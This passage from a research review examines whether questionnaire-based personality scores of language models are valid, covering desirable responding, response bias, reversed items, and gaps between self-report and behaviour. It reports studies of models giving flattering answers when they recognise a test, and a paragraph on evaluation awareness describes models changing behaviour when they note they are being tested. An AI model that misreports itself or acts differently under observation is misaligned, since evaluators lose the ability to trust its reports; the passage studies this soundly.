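| Long questionnaire and replies | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | .28 | .11 |

The first row is a lenient standard, because the short questionnaires are shortened versions of the long ones. Correlations over only five traits are also very coarse. For the long Big Five questionnaire, they ranged from -.50 to .90 across the eight models.

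The scoring of the replies may also lower the agreement. Long or unusual replies have low probabilities whatever trait they express, and each trait has its own set of replies, so a trait could rank last because its replies are hard to predict. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length, but that adjustment doesn't correct for unusual wording. Comparing replies to the same request with one another would be a fairer test.

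Even a perfect comparison would not explain why the two profiles differ. The researchers' explanation is that questionnaire items reveal what they measure, which lets models answer consistently and in a socially desirable way. They tested the first part of this by also collecting answers to their reworded items, which disguise what they measure. For both versions they calculated *eta-squared*, the share of the variation in a model's item scores that depends on which trait the item measures:

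eta-squared = variation between the trait averages / total variation between items

Eta-squared is 1 if a model scores 5 on every agreeableness item, 4 on every openness item and so on. Randomly assigning trait labels to the BFI items would give about .09. The eight models averaged .49 on the original items and .24 on the disguised ones, and eta-squared fell for every model. On the values questionnaire, the average fell only from .53 to .43, and for three models it did not fall.

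About half of the consistency on the BFI disappeared when the items were harder to recognise. But disguising an item also makes it narrower. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation, so people's answers might become less consistent too. If the same rewording lowered eta-squared much less in people, that would be better evidence that recognition matters.

The study also compared four models before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the original values items, eta-squared rose from .42 before tuning to .61 after, while on the disguised items it stayed at .45. We would expect this if assistants learn to give approved answers whenever they can recognise which value an item measures. But the evidence comes from only four pairs of models, and the BFI showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

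### Pairs of equally desirable statements

If models choose flattering answers, one remedy is to have them choose between equally flattering ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) introduces a Big Five questionnaire of this kind. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated 98 statements from 1 to 9 for how desirable each would be in an adult. Both models' ratings of a sample of 100 adjectives correlated at .95 with people's ratings.

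A program then selected 30 pairs of statements about different traits with nearly equal ratings. The largest difference within a pair was 0.18 points. Here are two of the pairs:

- "Accept people as they are" (agreeableness, 8.75) and "Enjoy hearing new ideas" (openness, 8.75)
- "Don't put my mind on the task at hand" (low conscientiousness, 1.65) and "Often feel blue" (neuroticism, 1.63)

The respondent states which of the two is more accurate and by how much, on a seven-point scale. Simply counting points would not work, because every point for one trait is a point lost by another, so all respondents would have the same total. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which each statement has a *utility*, meaning how strongly it applies to the respondent. The answer depends on the difference:

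comparison = (utility of right statement - utility of left statement) / √2

Suppose the left statement has a utility of 0.5 and the right one 1.0. The comparison is (1.0 − 0.5) / √2 = 0.35. If the respondent tries to look better and raises both utilities by 1, to 1.5 and 2.0, the comparison is still 0.35 because the difference between them hasn't changed.

The researchers tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite; and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. As each person, it completed the paired questionnaire and gave ordinary ratings of the same 60 statements, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

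Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons between honest and flattering answers. With ordinary ratings, all 45 showed a significant shift in the desirable direction. With pairs, only four shifts were significant. The other 41 were not necessarily zero, because with 50 profiles and a correction for many tests, a shift has to be roughly half as large as the standard deviation of the shifts to count as significant. Okada and colleagues note that some models still shifted noticeably.

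A questionnaire could also limit flattering answers because it measures nothing, so the researchers checked whether the honest answers still matched the assigned profiles. For the paired statements, most correlations between answers and profiles were .50 or higher, somewhat lower than for ordinary ratings. The pairs are at a disadvantage here because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

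However, the cancelling can also hide real differences between respondents. If one respondent really is more agreeable and more open than another, both utilities are higher and the comparison may come out the same. Pairs are therefore better at showing which traits stand out in a model than whether it is desirable in every respect, which is how many chatbots describe themselves.

The prompt told the models to make a good impression, so the experiment measures how far they can distort their answers on request. It doesn't show that they distort their answers without being asked, or that using pairs would remove the shift that Salecha and colleagues found under neutral instructions. Researchers could test this by presenting the pairs one at a time and then all together, without mentioning impressions.

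### Separating recognition from everything else

Showing more items at once makes a test easier to recognise, but it also makes the prompt longer and lets each answer influence the next. O'Malley's list of alternatives includes two more: a long questionnaire may lead the model to write in a clinical style, and a mixture of good and bad items may pull its answers towards the middle. These explanations predict different results if researchers vary the conditions separately:

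| What the model sees | If recognition matters | If length matters | If consistency with earlier answers matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, labelled as part of a personality test | Shift | No shift | No shift |
| One item among 19 unrelated statements | No shift | Shift | No shift |
| One item to answer, with 19 other test items left unanswered | Shift | Shift | No shift |
| 20 test items, all answered | Shift | Shift | Shift |

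When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers became more socially desirable even with one item per prompt. The shift was about as large as when the model saw five unlabelled items. Neither a long prompt nor earlier answers can explain the shift in the single-item case, so this result is the best evidence that knowing about the test can change the answers.

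This still does not prove that the same thing happens without the label. The label gives the model information that it might not infer or use on its own, and the words "Big Five personality survey" could affect the answer in other ways, such as by leading the model to answer as a typical survey participant instead of as an AI. A better comparison would use a second label of equal length that mentions a survey but not personality. O'Malley suggests this second condition, with neutral filler items to keep the length constant.

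Unpublished items would test only whether the shift depends on memorised items. If it does, it should disappear with new ones, but Salecha and colleagues' results with paraphrased items suggest that it wouldn't. Disguised items would test the effect of recognition itself, as long as researchers check that models recognise them less often and that people still answer them in the same way.

Researchers who study safety tests use a more direct method: they insert a remark about being tested into a model's written reasoning and compare its answers with and without the remark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for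 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, looked for a related effect in two small models after harmful training and found that their behaviour changed no less on the questions that looked most like tests. These experiments concern harmful requests and similar matters, where the pressure to look good may differ from that in a personality test, but inserting such remarks would also work with the BFI.

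Recognition can also grow during a run. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters answered a series of questions in one conversation and increasingly remarked that someone was testing them. A character whose description made it wary of exploitation remarked on this the most. Each character had only one run, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that late items in a long conversation may not be comparable with early ones. Shuffling the items would spread the effect evenly over the traits but would not remove it.

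### More repeatable and less informative

If recognition does make models give approved answers, it can raise reliability and lower validity at the same time. Suppose that the scores of a group of models vary for three unrelated reasons. The variances here are invented:

| Source of variance | Test not recognised | Test recognised |
|---|---|---|
| The trait | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| How strongly each model flatters itself | 0 | 0.06 |
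| Noise between runs | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Reliability | .67 | .80 |
| Share of variance due to the trait | 67% | 20% |

When models recognise the test, their scores move towards the desirable end and the differences between them in the trait shrink. Noise also shrinks, because the desirable answer is an easy choice in every run. The remaining differences mostly reflect how strongly each model favours desirable answers. These differences are stable, so they count as true-score variance, and reliability (true-score variance divided by total variance) rises from .20 / .30 = .67 to .08 / .10 = .80.

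Internal consistency can rise for the same reason. Salecha and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha above .8 for each trait and above .93 for all 100 items together. The second figure is high partly because there are so many items. The questionnaire measures five different traits, so a high alpha across all of them is not a sign of quality. A general tendency to give flattering answers would produce a high alpha by making answers to otherwise unrelated items correlate.

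Recognising the test doesn't always make scores more repeatable. In O'Malley's data, the standard deviation between runs was higher when the items were given together than when they were given separately in 14 of the 16 combinations. For GPT-4o's depression score, it was 3.5 points with the items together and 1.4 with them separate. Random variation probably cancels out less in a single reply because one answer can influence the next. A change in repeatability therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model has recognised a test.

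## Whether a repeatable score says anything about the model

A model that scores low on neuroticism in every run may have a calm *disposition*, a lasting tendency that shapes both what it does and what it says about itself. Alternatively, training may have taught it to deny distress, however it behaves. It may favour low numbers regardless of the item's content. Or it may give similar answers to similar sentences, which would make its answers look like a trait. Any of these could produce a repeatable score, so even the eight-month retest correlation of .93 can't show which explanation is right.

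### A habit of choosing high or low answers

Acquiescence also affects people, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect in human surveys. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue that *response bias* explains most of the differences between models. Response bias, of which acquiescence is the best-known form, is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content.

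The researchers tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Each model answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO and completed 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people for the IPIP-NEO and 1,507 people for the risk measures.

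Their method relies on reverse-scored items. A trait pushes raw answers to ordinary and reversed items in opposite directions, while response bias pushes them in the same direction. On a five-point scale, before any reverse-scoring:

average answer to ordinary items = trait + bias

average answer to reversed items = (6 - trait) + bias

Solving these gives:

trait = 3 + (ordinary average - reversed average) / 2

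bias = (ordinary average + reversed average) / 2 - 3

If a model averages 4.2 on ordinary neuroticism items and 3.4 on reversed ones, its trait score is 3.4 and its bias toward agreeing is 0.8. The model has agreed both that it worries and that it is relaxed, so most of the gap between its ordinary-item average and the midpoint comes from bias.

The same logic applies to differences between respondents. If these come mainly from the trait, people or models with high averages on the ordinary items have low averages on the reversed ones. If they come mainly from bias, both averages rise together. With r as the correlation between the two averages across respondents:

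share of differences due to bias = (1 + r) / 2

For neuroticism, r was -.82 in people and +.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models.

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Excluding them lowers the models' share only to between 78% and 87%. Bias declined only weakly with size among the open models. It was smaller in the ten proprietary models, but that is too few for a separate estimate, so the headline figures mainly describe open models.

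These shares describe only differences between models, so the result is evidence mainly against ranking models by personality, not against claims that all chatbots share certain traits.

Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so the bias is also not simply eagerness to please. Socially desirable responding would appear as a trait in this analysis, because a model that answers in a way that makes it look calm rejects "worries a lot" and accepts "is relaxed". Even the 10% to 19% of differences that the method attributes to traits may therefore partly reflect socially desirable responding.

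### Why a high alpha does not rule this out

A high Cronbach's alpha shows that the items of a scale have something in common, but not what it is.

Suppose models' answers to each item vary for three unrelated reasons: the trait (variance 0.02), response bias (0.20) and noise (0.20). On a scale of ten ordinary items, any two items share the trait and the bias, so their covariance is 0.22 and their correlation is 0.22 / 0.42 = .52. Alpha is then .92, which most psychologists would consider excellent.

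If five of the items are replaced with reversed ones, bias raises the scores on the ordinary items and, after reverse-scoring, lowers those on the reversed items. Two items of the same kind still have a covariance of 0.22, but an ordinary and a reversed item have a covariance of 0.02 - 0.20 = -0.18. The positive and negative values almost cancel out, and alpha falls to -.06, even though the models and their trait have not changed.

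Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Across 29 scales and tasks, the average correlation between items fell almost perfectly in line with the share of reversed items (r = -.95). Alpha was between .85 and .96 on instruments with hardly any reversed items, but around zero or below on balanced ones, with one task reaching -.52. In people the relationship was much weaker (r = -.41), and balanced scales were still internally consistent.

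The pattern also appeared in all ten combinations of prompt settings the researchers tried. Models' trouble with negation doesn't seem to explain it, since leaving out reversed items that contain negations barely changed the Big Five results.

A researcher could therefore change a model's apparent personality by choosing different items. A model that agrees with every item would score as anxious on a scale of ordinary neuroticism items and as calm on a scale of reversed ones. Both scales would have a high alpha and give repeatable scores.

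### Similar sentences, similar answers

The wording of the items can also make a scale coherent. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* (Ravenda, Preti and colleagues, 2025) used sentence embeddings to find which items in a questionnaire were closest in meaning, then checked whether people's answers to those items were also the most strongly correlated. The public data came from 39,775 people who answered a 42-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, and about a million who answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire.

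The best encoder compared the wording of the items without access to anyone's answers. For 95% of the depression, anxiety and stress items and 82% of the Big Five items, the three other items closest in wording included the one whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to that item. Three items picked at random would include it about 7% and 6% of the time, respectively.

Ravenda and colleagues offer two interpretations. Questionnaires may partly create the structure that psychologists find in them, because people who agree with one sentence tend to agree with its near-paraphrases. Or the wording may predict the answers because language reflects which feelings and habits actually go together. Both could be true, and the data can't distinguish between them.

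The first interpretation is harder to dismiss for language models. The BFI's neuroticism scale includes "Worries a lot", "Can be tense" and "Gets nervous easily". A model trained to deny having feelings will reject all three, while one trained to play a relatable character may accept them. The items will correlate strongly across many models, even though they measure only a rule about whether to claim feelings.

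Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, goes further and argues that a good psychological scale should produce answers that a purely linguistic mechanism can't reproduce. The argument, which Liu uses to promote his own measurement framework, conflates two kinds of prediction. Wording can predict which items will correlate, but it can't by itself predict which respondent will score high. If all models read the items in the same way and nothing else distinguished them, they would all get the same score.

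In *COMPASS 2.0*, Baihan Lin (2026) had language models score psychiatric symptoms from clinical interviews with 275 people. The relationships among the symptom scores resembled those in the participants' own questionnaires, even after Lin matched each participant with someone else's answers. A sensible structure is therefore no evidence that the scores describe the right individual, so a model's answers could reproduce the Big Five without describing that model.

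### Comparing scores with conduct

If a score reflects a disposition, it should predict what the model does, but some behavioural tasks test this poorly. In a multiple-choice task, a model that always picks option B may appear risk-seeking if B happens to be the risky option. Meyer and colleagues found that such tasks suffered from response bias at least as much as questionnaires. Studies that examine what models write in reply to ordinary requests avoid this problem.

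Jung and colleagues paired each of their three questionnaires with such a request. To test for sexism, they had models write reference letters for men and women, then counted the gender-stereotyped words. To test for racism, they had models recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in being Black or white. For the morality questionnaire, they had models give advice on everyday dilemmas.

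Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism, for example, also tended to score higher on racism (r = .47). But the scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it emphasised warmth and generosity in its letters for women. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but treat Black and white users more differently.

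The researchers suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The comparison included only 16 models, so a rank correlation has to reach about .5 to be statistically significant. Each questionnaire was also paired with only one task. The study is stronger evidence that low scores don't guarantee fair treatment than that they predict unfair treatment.

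Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used statements and behavioural tests that corresponded much more closely. They reworded questionnaire items as statements about giving advice, then turned each statement into scenarios in which a user has to choose between two actions. They compared self-reports with advice only where fewer than 70% of people agreed on what to do, to avoid cases with an obviously right answer.

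All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That contrast alone isn't conclusive, because the midpoint of a rating scale needn't correspond to 50% of a set of scenarios. But the self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice, and this comparison doesn't depend on the midpoint.

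### A questionnaire written for models

These failures might only show that human questionnaires contain the wrong questions for models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Statistical analysis produced five scales, all with an alpha of at least .93.

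Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. These are the correlations across models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | -.10 | .25 | .31 |
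| Guardedness | -.14 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 |

Self-reports correlated with human ratings at only .09 on average. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because a perfect questionnaire could have reached correlations of .55 to .78 despite the noise. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where people could see that some models were more cautious than others, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't reflect this. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

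Verbosity is a partial exception, although its 95% confidence interval runs from -.18 to .70. Models that described themselves as wordy did not write noticeably longer replies (r = .12).

Response bias is probably not the main cause. Within each final scale, the ordinary and reversed items gave similar scores, though the boldness and verbosity scales kept few reversed items. The item format may matter more. Contreras also wrote self-report items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. Models' scores on these were unrelated to their scores on the agree-or-disagree self-report items about the same tendency (r = -.07).

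In the same study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with language models' ratings of the behaviour but at .18 with human ratings. A researcher who had used only language models as judges would have concluded that this scale worked.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Questions about a specific intention predict them much better, with correlations of about .47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the two kinds of question in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models Big Five questions as well as questions about their attitudes and intentions for the exact task the models were about to do, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

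The researchers ran each model under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and instructions, and calculated correlations across these runs. In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, except in a test of implicit bias. The best Big Five correlations on the other three tasks were only .06 to .07. Most of the success disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations:

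| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | .47 | -.07 | -.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | -.59 | -.66 | .98 |

The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one set-up predicted its behaviour in the other. How much models gave in to others' opinions changed once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The questionnaire had apparently influenced this behaviour rather than measured an existing tendency.

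The honesty result is the best evidence for a disposition, but the honesty task asks models how confident they are, so it resembles a questionnaire more than a card game does. The result for implicit bias is stable but negative, meaning that models gave more stereotyped answers in runs where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations.

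These correlations are across runs of one model, whereas Contreras compared different models. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a questionnaire could predict when a model will take more risks without showing which of two models takes more risks.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, most of the same researchers looked for a shared cause inside four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. Patterns derived from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed their risk-taking in none of 40. Patterns derived from the models' own choices changed their behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on their self-descriptions. Combining the two kinds of pattern usually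 made a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse.

At least in small models, no single internal "love of risk" seems to control both questionnaire answers and gambling behaviour. But the behaviour itself also showed little sign of a general disposition, because patterns taken from one gambling task kept only 7% of their effect on the other.

### What still supports a disposition

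Training a model to behave a certain way can also change how it describes itself. The steering paper cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. If ordinary training sometimes has the same effect, some self-descriptions may be accurate even though most of those tested so far are not.

There is also evidence that models differ in more than response bias. In *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), models rated words on 14 qualities, including how pleasant or moral they were. The analysis separated the rating patterns all models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's remaining differences on particular words. These remaining differences accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variation, depending on the quality, and formed a recognisable pattern for each model.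 It is still unknown whether such patterns affect anything a user would notice.

A single number may not be able to describe a model's disposition, even if the disposition is real. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour in concrete scenarios. Behaviour also depended on the model's role, such as making its own decision, giving advice or carrying out a task. The difference between the highest and lowest of four roles averaged 23.4 points. A single boldness score could not accurately describe a model that is bold when it gives advice and careful when it carries out tasks.

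### Measuring what training does to self-description

Plisiecki and colleagues agree that human trait scores are a poor guide to models, but they think questionnaires can still be useful. They argue that earlier researchers looked for the wrong traits. They analyzed which answers varied together across models, and used the results to build the distress and warmth scales that held up well under retesting and rewording.

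Their *two-process theory* attributes the scores on the scales to how companies turn a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *persona installation*, training teaches the model to describe itself as warm, absorbed and interested in meaning. In *attribution gating*, training discourages it from attributing distress or other troubling experiences to itself, although it can still describe them in other people.

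To test this, they compared 67 base models with the assistants made from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, warmth scores rose by 0.20 on average. They rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average change was positive for all 11 organisations whose models they tested. Distress scores rose by only 0.04 on average, with individual changes ranging from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.41. A general increase in agreement can't easily explain this contrast, because most items on both scales are positively worded, so it should have raised both scores.

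Some of the evidence for gating comes from asking models to answer as a typical person. Among the 41 models in the earlier retest, the quarter with the lowest distress scores averaged 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. The quarter with the highest scores averaged 0.54 and 0.58. The low-scoring models could evidently produce answers that showed more distress, but withheld them when answering as themselves.

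Gating also seems to be stronger in larger assistants. Model size and distress scores correlated at -.42 among assistants but at +.11 among base models. The researchers had not predicted this difference, so it needs confirmation in new models.

The theory has weaknesses. Some of the change in warmth may come from how the models were tested. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers forced them to answer with a number, while the assistants answered in ordinary chats. The scales also have so few reversed items that they are exposed to the problem Meyer and colleagues describe. Across the larger set of models, the correlation between the two scales fell from .36 to .03 after a correction for acquiescence. The correction relies on only four items, so it may be incomplete.

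The theory explains why the scores predict behaviour poorly without treating them as noise. If training shapes how a model describes itself separately from how it acts, its self-descriptions can be stable and differ from those of other models, yet reveal little about how it will act. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore limit their claims to self-presentation and cite Contreras's results as consistent with this.

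### What each reading allows

The readings can all be partly true of one score, but they permit different uses:

| If the score mainly reflects | Reasonable uses | Uses it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition | Predicting the behaviour against which researchers have checked the score, in the same kind of setting | Predicting other behaviour, or behaviour in another role |
| Trained self-description | Comparing how companies train models to talk about themselves, and spotting changes after an update | Judging how safe, fair or cautious a model is in use |
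| Response bias | Correcting a model's answers to other questionnaires and surveys | Describing a personality or ranking models on a trait |
| The meaning of the items | Finding redundant items and improving the questionnaire | Describing any particular model |

A company that wants a cautious assistant needs a score that predicts how the model will behave, and the evidence for that kind of score is weakest. The company would do better to collect the model's replies to realistic requests and have people rate them. A researcher who wants to know whether an update changed how a model talks about its feelings can use a questionnaire if it has enough reversed items to distinguish a change in self-description from a change in response bias.

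None of these uses includes finding out whether a model has experiences. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that neither a high nor a low distress score is evidence of whether a model suffers, because training can produce either. Training one Qwen model to be an assistant lowered its distress score from 0.47 to 0.08. This changed what the model said about distress, but the questionnaire can't show whether the training changed anything else.
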